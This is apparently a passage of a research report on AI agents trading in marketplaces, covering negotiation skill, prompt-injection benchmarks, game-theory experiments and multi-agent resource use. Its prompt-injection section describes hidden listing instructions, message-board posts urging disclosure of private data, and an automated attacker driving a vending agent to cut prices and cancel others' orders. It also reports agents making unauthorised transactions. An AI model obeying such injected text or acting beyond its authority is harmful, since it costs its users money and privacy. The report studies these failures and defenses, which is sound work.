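Some participants told their agents to bargain hard, but this did not make up for a weaker model. Anthropic found that the instruction had no statistically significant effect on their chance of selling or on what they paid. Their items sold for about $6 more, almost entirely because they had set higher asking prices. Training a model in negotiation might do more than such an instruction. The price gap appeared even though the market was friendly, with colleagues trading small items, and nobody had set out to exploit the weaker agents.

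### Prompt injection in 2026

Opus 4.5 was the better bargainer in Project Deal, but a hostile stranger could still take control of it through text. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, in which single strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. Some rival models did much worse, with rates as high as 92%.

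Newer models resist attacks far better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports results on a later Gray Swan benchmark of 1,130 attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads. The chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeded was 2.0% for Opus 5, 5.5% for its predecessor Opus 4.8, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

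In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a score of 8.5% for Astra on a larger set of 1,810 Gray Swan attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27.0% on that set, which suggests that it is harder, so Astra's score is not directly comparable with Opus 5's 2.0%.

OpenAI also tested whether an agent would obey instructions that seemed to come from other agents. It placed a simulated message board in the agent's browser, with posts that urged the agent to disclose private information, promise future favours or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of trials, and Astra in none.

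An attack that rarely succeeds can still be profitable in a marketplace. As Anthropic points out, one text on a public page can compromise any agent that processes it. A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. At that rate, if 10,000 buyers' agents read the laptop listing with the hidden instruction to pay immediately, 20 would obey. The failures may also come in clusters, because many agents run on the same model and a text that works on one may work on the others.

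Persistence helps the attacker too. In Anthropic's coding test, only 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, but when the attacker made 200 attempts per scenario, at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. The test favoured the attacker, who could practise on the same scenarios beforehand.

A counterpart in a negotiation can also keep trying by sending more messages. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* describes an independent test of 15 models by Cisco, the networking company. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.7% of the time with a single message and 24.7% with a longer conversation. The rates were 3.6% and 16.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, and 18.1% and 73.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. Cisco's attackers wrote to the models directly, so these figures do not measure resistance to instructions hidden in a listing.

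### Is a more capable model a safer one?

Within the GPT-5.6 family, more capable models seem to resist exploitation better. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three, scored 20.0% on the Gray Swan benchmark, where lower is better, compared with 30.4% and 43.9% for the other two.

Anthropic's models don't follow this pattern. The company tested them in a web browser, making ten attack attempts in each of 129 scenarios. Without additional safeguards, 29.7% of attempts succeeded against Claude Mythos 5 and only 0.93% against Claude Sonnet 5, although Mythos 5 is the more powerful model. On the Gray Swan benchmark, however, Mythos 5 was the safer of the two. Results for Opus 4.6, an earlier model, also depended heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reported that it resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment, but that in a graphical environment the attacker had succeeded 78.6% of the time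 by the 200th attempt.

Extended thinking did not reliably help either. With it turned on, the success rate of attacks against Opus 4.8 fell from 17.4% to 7.0% in the coding test but rose from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser.

Training against specific attacks probably accounts for much of the recent progress. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to find successful attacks. OpenAI rewarded GPT-Red for breaking a group of defending models, and rewarded the defenders for resisting and finishing their task. It then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI’s GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on a test of direct injections. But on the Gray Swan benchmark of hidden instructions, reported in Anthropic's system card, GPT-5.6 Sol was hardly better than GPT-5.5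 (20.0% against 20.8%). Resistance to one kind of attack evidently did not carry over to the other. OpenAI continued this approach with Astra, which did much better on both kinds.

In Anthropic's browser test, no attack succeeded against Mythos 5, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5 when two checks outside the model were switched on. One check flags suspicious text before the model acts on it, and the other blocks dangerous actions. Without the checks, Mythos 5 had failed at least once in 71 of the 129 scenarios. Still, zero successes in 1,290 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of about 0.2%, and the result covers only Anthropic's own software. OpenAI conceded in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

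These checks work whatever the model concludes, so they resemble platform-level controls. But the company that supplies the buyer's agent runs them, and they do not require the marketplace's cooperation.

### What a different platform would fix

The first-offer bias looks like the easiest failure to remove. A marketplace could hold all proposals for a minute and then show them together in random order, so that answering first brings no advantage. Bansal and colleagues did not test such a rule, but their search results suggest it could work, since the stronger models chose evenly among businesses shown side by side. A model like Qwen3-4B would still favour whichever business was listed third, but random order would stop the same seller from always benefiting. Developers could instead tell their agents to wait for several offers, but that would protect only the customers whose agents had been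 given that instruction.

Better search would recover much of what agents lose when they choose from long lists, since their results are near-optimal when they are given three well-matched businesses. The platform would need to know what each business really offers. It could then also replace some of the sellers' claims with facts it has checked, such as a restaurant's latest health inspection. A false award would then persuade fewer agents, including weak ones like GPT-OSS-20B.

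Limits on actions can contain a successful injection if they are set sensibly. The Hacker News describes a test in which GPT-Red attacked a real vending machine run by an AI agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new $100 item for the same amount and cancel another customer's order. The machine enforced its minimum price, but that minimum was $0.50, far too low to be useful. A minimum at each item's purchase cost would have prevented the loss on the sales, whatever GPT-Red wrote. A rule that only the customer who placed an order can cancel it would have stopped the cancellation.

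A rule can help even when it is only an instruction to the agent. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous requests and confusing permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests. When OpenAI added a policy that told it when to ask the user for approval, the rate fell to 7.4%, close to the newer Astra's 6.8% without the policy. With the policy, Astra's rate was 4.3%. The agent can still disregard such a policy, so there is reason to have the payment system enforce approvals as well.

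The price gap in Project Deal would be harder to remove. Fixed prices would eliminate the bargaining that Haiku does badly, but they would also prevent worthwhile sales when the price does not suit both sides. Giving everyone the same model, as Anthropic did in two of its runs, avoids this problem but requires an operator that can decide which agents take part. An open ecosystem has no such operator.

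## Does skill in game theory make an agent harder to exploit?

When no operator can give every trader the same agent, the owner of a weak bargainer has to look for a better one. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 separately measure how well an agent understands its counterpart and how well it acts on that understanding. They suggest that language models are much better at working out what a counterpart wants than at using that information. Training can narrow the gap, at least in price negotiations.

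### Knowing what the other side wants

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues at Salesforce, 2026) tested whether an agent bargains better once it knows the other side's priorities. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent negotiated the sale of a car. The contract had ten terms, including the price, the delivery date, the warranty and the trade-in value of the buyer's old car. Each agent scored contracts using its own randomly drawn weights for these terms. Scores ran from 0, equivalent to walking away, to 1, the agent's ideal contract.

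In some conditions, an agent also received a ranked list of the other side's priorities, with advice to demand something in return for conceding anything the other side valued and to keep as much of the surplus as possible. Both sides ran on Qwen3-235B, an open model from 2025, and each condition had 100 negotiations.

| Who had the list | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
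| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer's score rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044. The buyer's gain is too large to plausibly be due to chance, but the seller's loss could be. When the experiment was repeated with another model, DeepSeek-R1, the buyer gained almost the same amount (0.070) and the seller lost only 0.016. So the list may not have hurt the seller, but it clearly didn't help.

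The agents had understood the list. They wrote out their reasoning before each message, and Cosentino and colleagues used a language model to extract what each agent believed about its counterpart. By the middle of a negotiation, roughly 70% of the priorities that informed agents named were correct. Before making any offer, one buyer's agent noted that the seller wanted a high price, a sedan and annual servicing but cared little about the trade-in value, so the agent could push on that point.

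The researchers measured how far each new offer moved towards what the agent believed the other side wanted, and how far it moved towards the agent's own top priorities. A good negotiator does both at once, for example by agreeing to supply a truck instead of a sedan in return for a higher price. In the experiment, offers that conceded something typically brought the agent no gain on its own priorities, and sometimes a loss. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its preference in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who conceded on the model or interior got about the same price as sellers who did not.

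Across 123 sedan sales, the final price correlated mainly with the first price anyone named, and only weakly with how much either side cared about price. The researchers did not set the opening prices, so the relationship may not be causal. If it is, a seller's agent could exploit such buyers by naming a high price first, even if it knew nothing about them.

Cosentino and colleagues then tried to force better trades by requiring both agents, before each offer, to name a term to give up, a term to demand and the package that combined them. Deals came no closer to being efficient, where an efficient deal is one that can't be improved for one side without making it worse for the other. Among informed agents, the share of failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%. In one case, the buyer's agent offered a 15% down payment in exchange for a $7,000 trade-in, and the seller's agent countered with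 free accessories in exchange for a $5,000 trade-in. Each package was a sensible trade, but the second undid the first instead of building on it.

Both agents were told that making a deal was important and that any deal above the walk-away point was better than none, which may be one reason why so few agents demanded something in return for a concession. Every condition included these instructions, so they can't explain why the seller's list helped the buyer.

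### A counterpart with known rules

When two language models bargain, it is hard to tell a skilled agent from one with a weak opponent. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with a benchmark called TERMS-Bench. The counterpart is a program with a hidden limit price, urgency and stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). Fixed formulas determine when it accepts, how far it concedes and when it walks away, and a language model only puts these decisions into words. The researchers can therefore estimate what an ideal negotiator would have earned.

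Thirteen models each took part in 1,800 negotiations over a single price. The table shows some of their results, alongside those of a simple rule that concedes 30% of the remaining distance to its limit each round.

| Agent | Share of available surplus | Possible deals closed | Error in beliefs about counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 99.3% | 0.222 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.6% | 99.2% | 0.228 |
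| Grok 4.20 | 60.1% | 99.1% | 0.212 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 52.2% | 99.9% | 0.247 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.9% | 52.2% | 0.251 |
| Simple 30% rule | 38.7% | 99.9% | none |

Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs of the 13 models but ranked ninth in surplus. Doubao closed nearly every possible deal but captured only about half of the available surplus.

In this test, the models seldom accepted an outright loss, the worst outcome for their principals. When no price could suit both sides, 12 of the 13 never agreed to a deal. A counterpart could therefore exploit them mainly by taking a larger share of the gain.

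Even GPT-4o-mini passed that test, but it did badly when profit also depended on resale value, delivery costs and overheads. It walked away from 66% of these negotiations and lost money on about a third of the deals it closed. Claude Opus 4.6 earned $68,592 over the same 192 scenarios, compared with $48,776 for the best simple rule.

Zhang and colleagues found that all 13 models they tested captured less surplus when a counterpart's messages hinted at its stance than when the messages were neutral, even though the counterpart followed the same pricing rules in both cases. The hints were informative, so an agent could have used them, or ignored them and done no worse. The loss ranged from 0.9 percentage points for GPT-5.4 to 6.3 for Grok 4.20 and Claude Opus 4.6, and was statistically significant for nine models. Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss to agents conceding too much in response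 to friendly messages and behaving erratically under pressure.

This loss shrank for all 11 models that also bargained over real products from an Amazon price catalogue, where they could see a reference price. A known market price seems to give an agent a more reliable guide than the seller's tone. An operator could publish such prices for everyone.

Zhang and colleagues also gave some agents better information about the counterpart's hidden characteristics. One version of the prompt included the exact probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign to these characteristics given the conversation so far, and another included the true characteristics. The researchers then measured how far each version closed the gap between the agent's usual earnings and the ideal negotiator's.

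The exact probabilities closed 1% of the gap for Claude Opus 4.7 and 18% for Grok 4.20 and Claude Opus 4.6, and made GPT-4o-mini slightly worse. The true characteristics helped the strong models far more, closing the whole gap for Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.20 and 71% of it for Opus 4.6. They closed only about 2% for GPT-4o-mini. Opus 4.7 even beat the ideal negotiator, which is only an approximation. The benefit may not be dependable, because in further tests frontier agents closed only a limited fraction of the gap even when they were given the hidden information.

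A strong model can therefore often use a definite fact, such as that the seller will accept $400, but it gains much less from learning that there is a 60% chance of this. In a real market, the buyer's agent does not know for certain what the seller will accept, so its judgement under uncertainty matters most. The type of fact probably matters as well. A seller's limit price is easy to use because the agent only has to offer slightly more. The ranked lists in the Salesforce experiment were harder to use because the agents had to plan exchanges over several turns.

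### Calculating the odds and then ignoring them

In some games, an agent is safe only if nobody can predict what it will do. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked language models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise, and sent the same request 100 times. All eight models tested, which date from 2025 or earlier, picked the likelier answer. When the probability of "1" was 49%, they answered "0" nearly every time. Raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's setting for output randomness to its maximum made almost no difference.

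The models could often work out the right probabilities. In a problem about assigning genetic data to one of two genes, five models correctly calculated that they should answer "A" 40% of the time, but then answered "B" almost every time.

Yang and Zhang also used a version of matching pennies, in which two players secretly choose heads or tails. The model wins if the choices match and loses if they differ. The stake is $1.50 when the model chooses heads and $1 when it chooses tails. If the model plays heads with probability p, its average gain in dollars is 2.5p − 1 against an opponent who picks heads and 1 − 2.5p against one who picks tails. Both are zero at p = 0.4, so no opponent can beat that strategy in the long run. The models again found the right strategy but failed to play it. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 always chose tails, the likelier option. An opponent who knew this could pick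 heads and win $1 in every round.

Predictability can sometimes help an agent. In the laptop sale's equilibrium, the buyer's agent inspects three-quarters of the time. If it always inspects instead, a seller who learns of the habit does best to describe the laptop honestly, and the buyer gains $30, compared with an average of $20 in the equilibrium.

A small fine can turn this habit into a weakness, leaving the agent worse off than it would be with no fine. Suppose the marketplace fines every false listing $60, which is too little to stop the seller from lying. If the buyer's agent skips the inspection with probability q, a lie earns the seller 200q − 60 on average. Honesty earns $50, so lying and honesty earn the same when q is 55%. An agent that can randomise still averages $20 for the buyer. An agent that always takes the likelier option will always skip the inspection. A seller who notices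 this will lie every time, gaining $140 after the fine while the buyer loses $100.

The obvious remedy is to have the agent draw a random number with a line of code. Yang and Zhang report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 produced the right proportions when asked to do this, though they don't give the data. The agent also has to recognise that it needs to randomise. When they presented matching pennies as a story about a startup and a hostile competitor, the models mostly stopped looking for a mixed strategy and tried to outguess the opponent. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, argued that the competitor would expect it to choose the more profitable product, so it should choose the other one. A competitor running the same model could reason the same way, predict that choice and block it.

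### Training on the price paid

All these agents relied on general training and a prompt. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model specifically to bargain in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. A verifiable reward is a score that a program can calculate from the result, without a person or another model judging it.

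The buyer's agent had a private budget B, and the seller had a private cost C. If they agreed on a price P, the buyer's reward was

R = (B − P) / |B − C|

An agent scored 1 if it paid the seller's cost, and 0 if it paid its whole budget or made no deal. If the budget was below the cost, any deal would have given a negative score, so the agent had a reason to walk away. Offering more than the budget or sending a message in the wrong format ended the negotiation with a score of −1.

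The buyer was a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, which is small by current standards. It bargained for up to six rounds against a seller based on the same model. Software stopped the seller from agreeing to a price below its cost, so the buyer couldn't earn rewards from that kind of mistake. Training used 802 real products and ran for 60 steps of 512 negotiations each.

At first, the agent learned to open with lower offers. Between steps 12 and 20, its offers were so low that sellers often refused to deal, and the reward stopped rising. It then raised its opening offers somewhat, and the number of deals recovered. After step 30, its opening offers fell again, but it still closed about 90% of possible deals, and the conversations grew longer. Liu and colleagues attribute this last phase to more skilful persuasion. The agent may also have learned that this particular seller gives way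 if a buyer keeps pushing.

One test product was a cologne with a list price of $70, a buyer's budget of $56 and a seller's cost of $23.24. The untrained model opened at $50 and soon offered its full $56 budget, for a reward of 0. The trained model opened at $10, raised its offer to $25 and then $30, and bought the cologne for $30. Its reward was (56 − 30) / (56 − 23.24), or about 0.79.

The next table gives average rewards on 128 products that were not in the training set. Each of the three hostile sellers was the training seller with one added instruction, either to beg desperately, to insult and threaten the buyer, or to refuse almost every offer.

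| Seller | Trained 30B buyer | Same buyer before training | GPT-5.4 as buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.766 | 0.013 | 0.402 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.408 | −0.274 | 0.182 |
| Begging | 0.695 | −0.017 | 0.380 |
| Insulting | 0.499 | −0.158 | 0.126 |
| Unyielding | 0.117 | −0.369 | −0.001 |

The result against GPT-5.4 is the best evidence that the agent had learned more than the habits of one seller, but the exact figure is doubtful. Liu and colleagues report 0.408 as both the average reward and the share of surplus captured in completed deals. These two figures should differ, because a quarter of the negotiations failed and a failure scores at most 0. If 0.408 is the share in completed deals, the average reward is about 0.31. The corresponding figure for the GPT-5.4 buyer is about 0.17, so the trained agent would still be well ahead.

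Training also taught the agent to stay within its budget. Before training, it offered more than its budget in 10.4% of negotiations with the ordinary seller and 32.4% of those with GPT-5.4. Afterwards, the rates were 0.1% and zero. A payment limit would also block purchases over budget, but it wouldn't help the agent get a better price.

These results show that training can make an agent much harder to pressure into a poor bargain. They provide less evidence about deception, because price was the only term, both sides had the same product descriptions, and the hostile sellers used emotion and stubbornness instead of false claims about the goods. Also, no one trained a seller to beat this buyer. In the cologne negotiation, the buyer claimed it could go no higher than $30, although its budget was $56. A seller that had met this agent before might learn to ignore such claims and hold out for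 a higher price.

Hard bargaining also loses some deals. Against GPT-5.4, the trained agent closed 75% of deals, compared with 91.4% when GPT-5.4 was the buyer. That tradeoff is good for someone who can buy elsewhere, but perhaps not for someone who needs a particular item.

### Training on what the opponent was thinking

An agent rewarded only at the end of a negotiation can't tell which part of its reasoning was wrong. For two-player, turn-based games, *Strat-Reasoner* (He, Lai and colleagues, 2026) adds a score for each turn, based on how well the agent understood its opponent.

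At every turn, the agent reasons freely and then writes four short statements: what the opponent intended with its last move, what the opponent expects the agent to do now, what the agent intends, and how the opponent will respond. In the laptop sale, a buyer's agent that has just received an offer of $480 might write that the seller wants a quick sale and expects a counteroffer of $450. It might then decide to offer $430 and predict that the seller will come down to $460.

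During training, the developers can see what both agents wrote. They compare the statement about the opponent's intention with the intention the opponent recorded, the expected move with the opponent's own prediction, and the predicted response with the response that followed. A language model rates each match from 0 to 1, and the average of the three ratings is the score for the turn.

The agent writes several responses at each turn. Training favours those that score above the group's average and also takes into account the final result of the game, so an agent can't do well by predicting accurately if it then loses. He et al. report an average improvement of 22.1% across competitive and cooperative games, and say the gains carry over to games the agent didn't train on.

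This may not help much in bargaining, since the agents in the Salesforce result already understood their counterparts fairly well. Rewarding winning during training may matter more there than rewarding accurate predictions. The 22.1% also measures how well the agents played, not how much a determined opponent could take from them. The method also requires the opponent's private reasoning, which a developer can access when running both sides, but the agents that others bring to an open marketplace may reason very differently from the ones in training.

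### What repeated play can guarantee

Traders who meet repeatedly can learn from experience. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, argues that reasoning models can then reach an equilibrium without special training. The theorem applies to a fixed group of agents that play the same game forever, see every past move and value future payoffs somewhat less than present ones.

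It assumes that each agent begins with a range of hypotheses about how the others play and gives more weight to those that fit what the agent has seen. It also assumes that these initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning they don't rule out anything the others might really do.

The third assumption is that an agent picks one hypothesis at random, favoring the more probable ones, and plays the best response to it. Economists usually assume that a player calculates the best response to all its beliefs together, but Kang considers this unrealistic for language models because they produce their answers by random sampling.

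The theorem's last assumption excludes games in which every player does worse when the others know its move in advance than it could by keeping them guessing. Matching pennies is one of these games, so the guarantee doesn't apply where a failure to randomise is most dangerous. It does apply to the laptop sale, because a seller known to be honest makes $50, which is more than the $0 any seller makes if the buyer always declines.

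The proof has three steps. The first uses a 1993 result by the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, which shows that if an agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth, its predictions of what will actually happen become accurate over time. In the second step, the surviving hypotheses all make nearly the same predictions about the course of play, so whichever one the agent picks, the best response to it is almost the best response to the truth. In the third step, every agent is responding almost optimally to almost correct predictions, which puts them in an approximate equilibrium.

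The agents' behaviour converges in situations that arise, but they may never learn what the others would have done in situations that didn't. The theorem guarantees that they will eventually approach an equilibrium, but not which one or how soon.

Kang proves a weaker result for agents that respond only to the next move they predict. They converge to an equilibrium of a single round, so they miss arrangements that depend on the future. In the laptop market, for example, the buyer's agent could trust a seller's descriptions until it catches a lie, then never buy from that seller again. A lie would earn the seller $200 once and nothing afterwards, while honesty would earn $50 per sale. If the seller values each sale at a fraction d of the one before, honesty is worth $50 / (1 − d) in total, which is at least $200 when d is 0.75 or more. A seller this patient is honest without any fine, and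 the buyer gains $50 per sale without paying for inspections. But this works only if the buyer's agent can recognise the seller, who might return under another name.

To test the theory, Kang had copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small reasoning model, play each other in five repeated games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a game about marketing promotions. Some agents used the model as it was, some first predicted the opponent's next move, and some followed the full procedure, which was to pick a hypothesis about the opponent's strategy and plan ahead. Kang reports that the results matched the theory, which holds that one-step prediction can reach a single-round equilibrium but can't sustain arrangements that depend on future rounds. Playing against a copy is a favourable test, because an agent is more likely to have the right hypothesis about an opponent that reasons as it does than about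 one designed to surprise it.

### When an equilibrium leaves one side with little

Reaching an equilibrium gives an agent some protection. In equilibrium, each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself against the most hostile opponent, since otherwise it would gain by changing its strategy. The buyer's agent can always decline, so its average gain in equilibrium can't be below zero, and it would not keep losing $100 to the same lie.

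Anything above that minimum depends on which equilibrium the agents reach. In the repeated laptop sale, either of two equilibria would satisfy Kang's theorem. In one, which exists if the seller is patient enough, the seller is honest and the buyer trusts the seller and buys. In the other, the seller always lies, the buyer always refuses, and both get nothing.

An agent can make no strategic error and still get its user a bad price. Suppose a buyer's agent and a seller's agent both know that a laptop is worth $400 to the seller and $500 to the buyer. Each names a price, and the sale goes ahead only if the prices match. If both name $499, neither can gain by naming another price, because the sale would then fail. This is an equilibrium, but the buyer gets only $1 of the $100 surplus.

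The more patient side in a negotiation often gets more. In 1982 Ariel Rubinstein analysed a negotiation in which two sides take turns proposing how to divide a surplus, and each round of delay makes the surplus worth less to both. Suppose the seller values a gain in the next round at a fraction s of the same gain now, and the buyer values it at a fraction b. Let x be the seller's share when the seller proposes, and y the buyer's share when the buyer proposes.

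The buyer accepts a proposal if it gives her at least what she would get by waiting for her own turn, so the seller offers exactly that: 1 − x = b × y. By the same reasoning, the buyer's proposal satisfies 1 − y = s × x. Solving the two equations gives

x = (1 − b) / (1 − s × b)

The table applies this to the laptop, with the seller proposing first.

| Patience | Price | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
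|---|---|---|---|
| Both patient (s = 0.9, b = 0.9) | $453 | $47 | $53 |
| Hurried buyer (s = 0.9, b = 0.6) | $487 | $13 | $87 |
| Hurried seller (s = 0.6, b = 0.9) | $422 | $78 | $22 |

Both agents reason perfectly in all three rows. The hurried buyer loses $34 compared with the patient one, and better reasoning by her agent would not recover it as long as the seller knows how impatient she is.

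The principal can set an AI agent's patience in the prompt, perhaps without meaning to. An instruction to buy the laptop by tonight makes the agent less patient. The prompt in the Salesforce experiment goes further by saying that any deal above the walk-away point is better than none, which would lead an agent that took it literally to pay $499.

The buyer can protect herself in part by keeping her deadline out of her agent's messages. She can also tell the agent to pay no more than $460, even though the laptop is worth $500 to her. If the seller's agent believes this limit is firm, it does better to accept $460 than to lose the sale. But the seller can do the same and tell his agent to accept no less than $470. If both agents follow their instructions, they will miss a sale that would have benefited both principals.

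## What happens to other participants when agents become more strategic?

Bargaining skill, like a firm price limit, can leave both principals worse off if both use it. Suppose two principals trade through their agents and split a surplus of 10 evenly. Either can pay 1 for a skilled agent, which gains 2 from the other principal's share if the other agent is unskilled and nothing if it is skilled. If both pay, each ends up with 4 instead of 5.

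| | B keeps an ordinary agent | B buys skill |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps an ordinary agent | A 5, B 5 | A 3, B 6 |
| A buys skill | A 6, B 3 | A 4, B 4 |

If B doesn't buy skill, A gets 6 by buying it and 5 otherwise. If B does, A gets 4 by buying it and 3 otherwise. The same is true for B, so both buy it and end up with 4 each instead of 5. The surplus is no larger, and neither side has gained an advantage over the other. Neither can do better by giving up the skill alone, because it would then get 3. On price, the negotiator that Liu and colleagues trained is a purchase of this kind, since every dollar it saves the buyer costs the seller a dollar.

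### When skill is not wasteful

Skill can be worth its cost if it increases the surplus. Suppose each skilled agent also finds better trades worth an extra amount s, which the two sides share equally. If both principals buy skill, each gets 4 + s, which is better than the original 5 if s is more than 1, the cost of the skill. In the Salesforce car negotiations, an agent could have created such a gain by giving up a term worth little to its side in exchange for one worth more.

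Skill can also deter fraud, which helps people whose own agents lack it. In the laptop sale, a lie earns the seller $200 from a buyer who believes it, while honesty earns $50. Suppose a share k of buyers have agents that recognise a false description and decline, and the seller can't tell which buyers these are. A lie then earns $200 × (1 − k) on average, which is no more than the $50 from honesty once k reaches 75%. The seller then has no reason to lie to anyone, so the skilled agents protect the other quarter of buyers too. This protection disappears if the seller can identify the weak agents and lie only to them.

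### Crowding a shared resource

Agents can also harm one another without trading, by competing for a limited resource. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls one such failure "competitive resource overreach". Each agent's demand is reasonable on its own, but the total exceeds the limit, even though some other allocation would have worked.

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had groups of three or four language-model agents repeatedly decide whether to request one unit of a shared resource. The agents knew the capacity and the group size, saw recent totals and could not communicate. An agent scored a point for requesting when there was enough for everyone who asked, or for holding back when there was not. Otherwise it lost a point.

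When four agents shared a resource with two units, demand exceeded capacity in 72.5% of rounds for large models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and in 53.8% for small ones such as Claude 3 Haiku. If each agent had tossed a coin to decide whether to request a unit, demand would have exceeded capacity in 31.25% of rounds.

Mori and Johnson's explanation is that the models reason alike. If several agents read the same history and conclude that the resource will be free, they all request it. With a correlation of ρ between every pair of agents, the variance of total demand is 1 + (N − 1)ρ times what it would be if the N agents chose independently. For four agents and a correlation of 0.5, it is 2.5 times as large.

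The difference between large and small models is weak evidence, as Mori and Johnson acknowledge, because the runs also differed in other ways, including the personalities assigned in the prompts. With three large-model agents and one unit, overload ranged from 25% for cautious agents to 89% for optimistic ones. The 72.5% figure is also hard to reconcile with another result. The paper puts 19 of the 20 large-model agents from four-agent runs in a group whose members took part in an overload in only 20.6% of rounds on average. Overloading two units takes at least three of the four agents, so the 72.5% figure implies an average of at least 54% for these agents.

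Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, ran a similar game with seven very small models. Diverse models that learned from feedback caused more overloads when capacity was below about half the number of agents, and fewer when capacity was above that level. However, the simplest population had an advantage because its agents made requests with a probability that set average demand equal to capacity.

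Johnson also reports that, with one unit available, some agents won 84.2% of rounds even though the resource was overloaded 91.5% of the time. Staying away from an overloaded resource counted as a win, so most of these wins did not give the agent any of the resource.

Agents can also make the opposite mistake of using too little of a resource. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), agents left capacity unused even though they had correct evidence that it had increased. Agents with the same input respond with the same probabilities, which makes it hard for a group to spread out across the available options.

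### Free-riding by reasoning models

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents would contribute to a common pot. Seven agents played 15 rounds, choosing between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another and a group without such sanctions. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into the pot, which grew by 60% before the group's members shared it equally.

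If all seven agents contribute everything to one pot, each receives 32 tokens. If one contributes nothing, it ends up with about 47 and each of the others with 27. Each agent therefore does better by free-riding, unless the others punish it.

The payoffs below include a further 20 tokens that agents could spend on sanctions. Counting these, agents earn 52 per round if everyone cooperates fully and 40 if everyone free-rides.

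| Model | Average contribution | Free-riding (5 tokens or fewer) | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3% | 39.8 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7.2% | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning (one run) | 12.6 | 29.5% | 37.0 |

The conventional models, Llama and GPT-4o, contributed more than the reasoning models and earned more. In the group without sanctions, o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. At higher reasoning settings, though, o3-mini contributed more, earned less, and used punishment more often relative to rewards. All these models date from early 2025 or before.

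Behavior that helps the group may also hurt an agent's principal. An agent that contributes all 20 tokens to a pot shared with six free-riders gets back fewer than 5, while each free-rider ends up with almost 25. A principal who expects to meet free-riders therefore has a reason to choose a free-riding agent, just as A and B each had a reason to buy bargaining skill.

### What communication can change

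Agents often do better as a group if they can talk first. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) used a four-player Stag Hunt, a game in which cooperating gives each player the best outcome if the others also cooperate. Groups of four different models never cooperated without communication. When each agent could send one word beforehand, the cooperation rate was 96.7%. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1-preview showed the same pattern, so a reasoning model can cooperate when that is in its interest.

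Talking was less useful when the agents' interests conflicted. In a four-player version of the common-pot game with punishment, messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% when the pot grew by 60%, but average payoffs fell from 184.4 to 127.5. According to Madmoun and Lahlou, agents that signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. When the pot quadrupled, messages raised contributions from 55% to 100% and payoffs from 457.9 to 480. That case is much easier because each of the four players gets back every token it puts in, so it loses nothing by contributing.

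Lessons in strategy lowered agents' earnings in the same experiments. Some agents first played simpler games, including short Prisoner's Dilemmas, and then received strategic advice that Claude Opus 4.1 had written from the records. In the common-pot game they earned 153.6 on average, 27.4% less than agents with no preparation. Agents that played the same sequence but received only generic advice, such as to consider their options carefully, earned 251.1. Agents had learned from the strategic advice to expect betrayal, which was right for the short games but not for the longer one that followed.

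### Sellers that keep prices high

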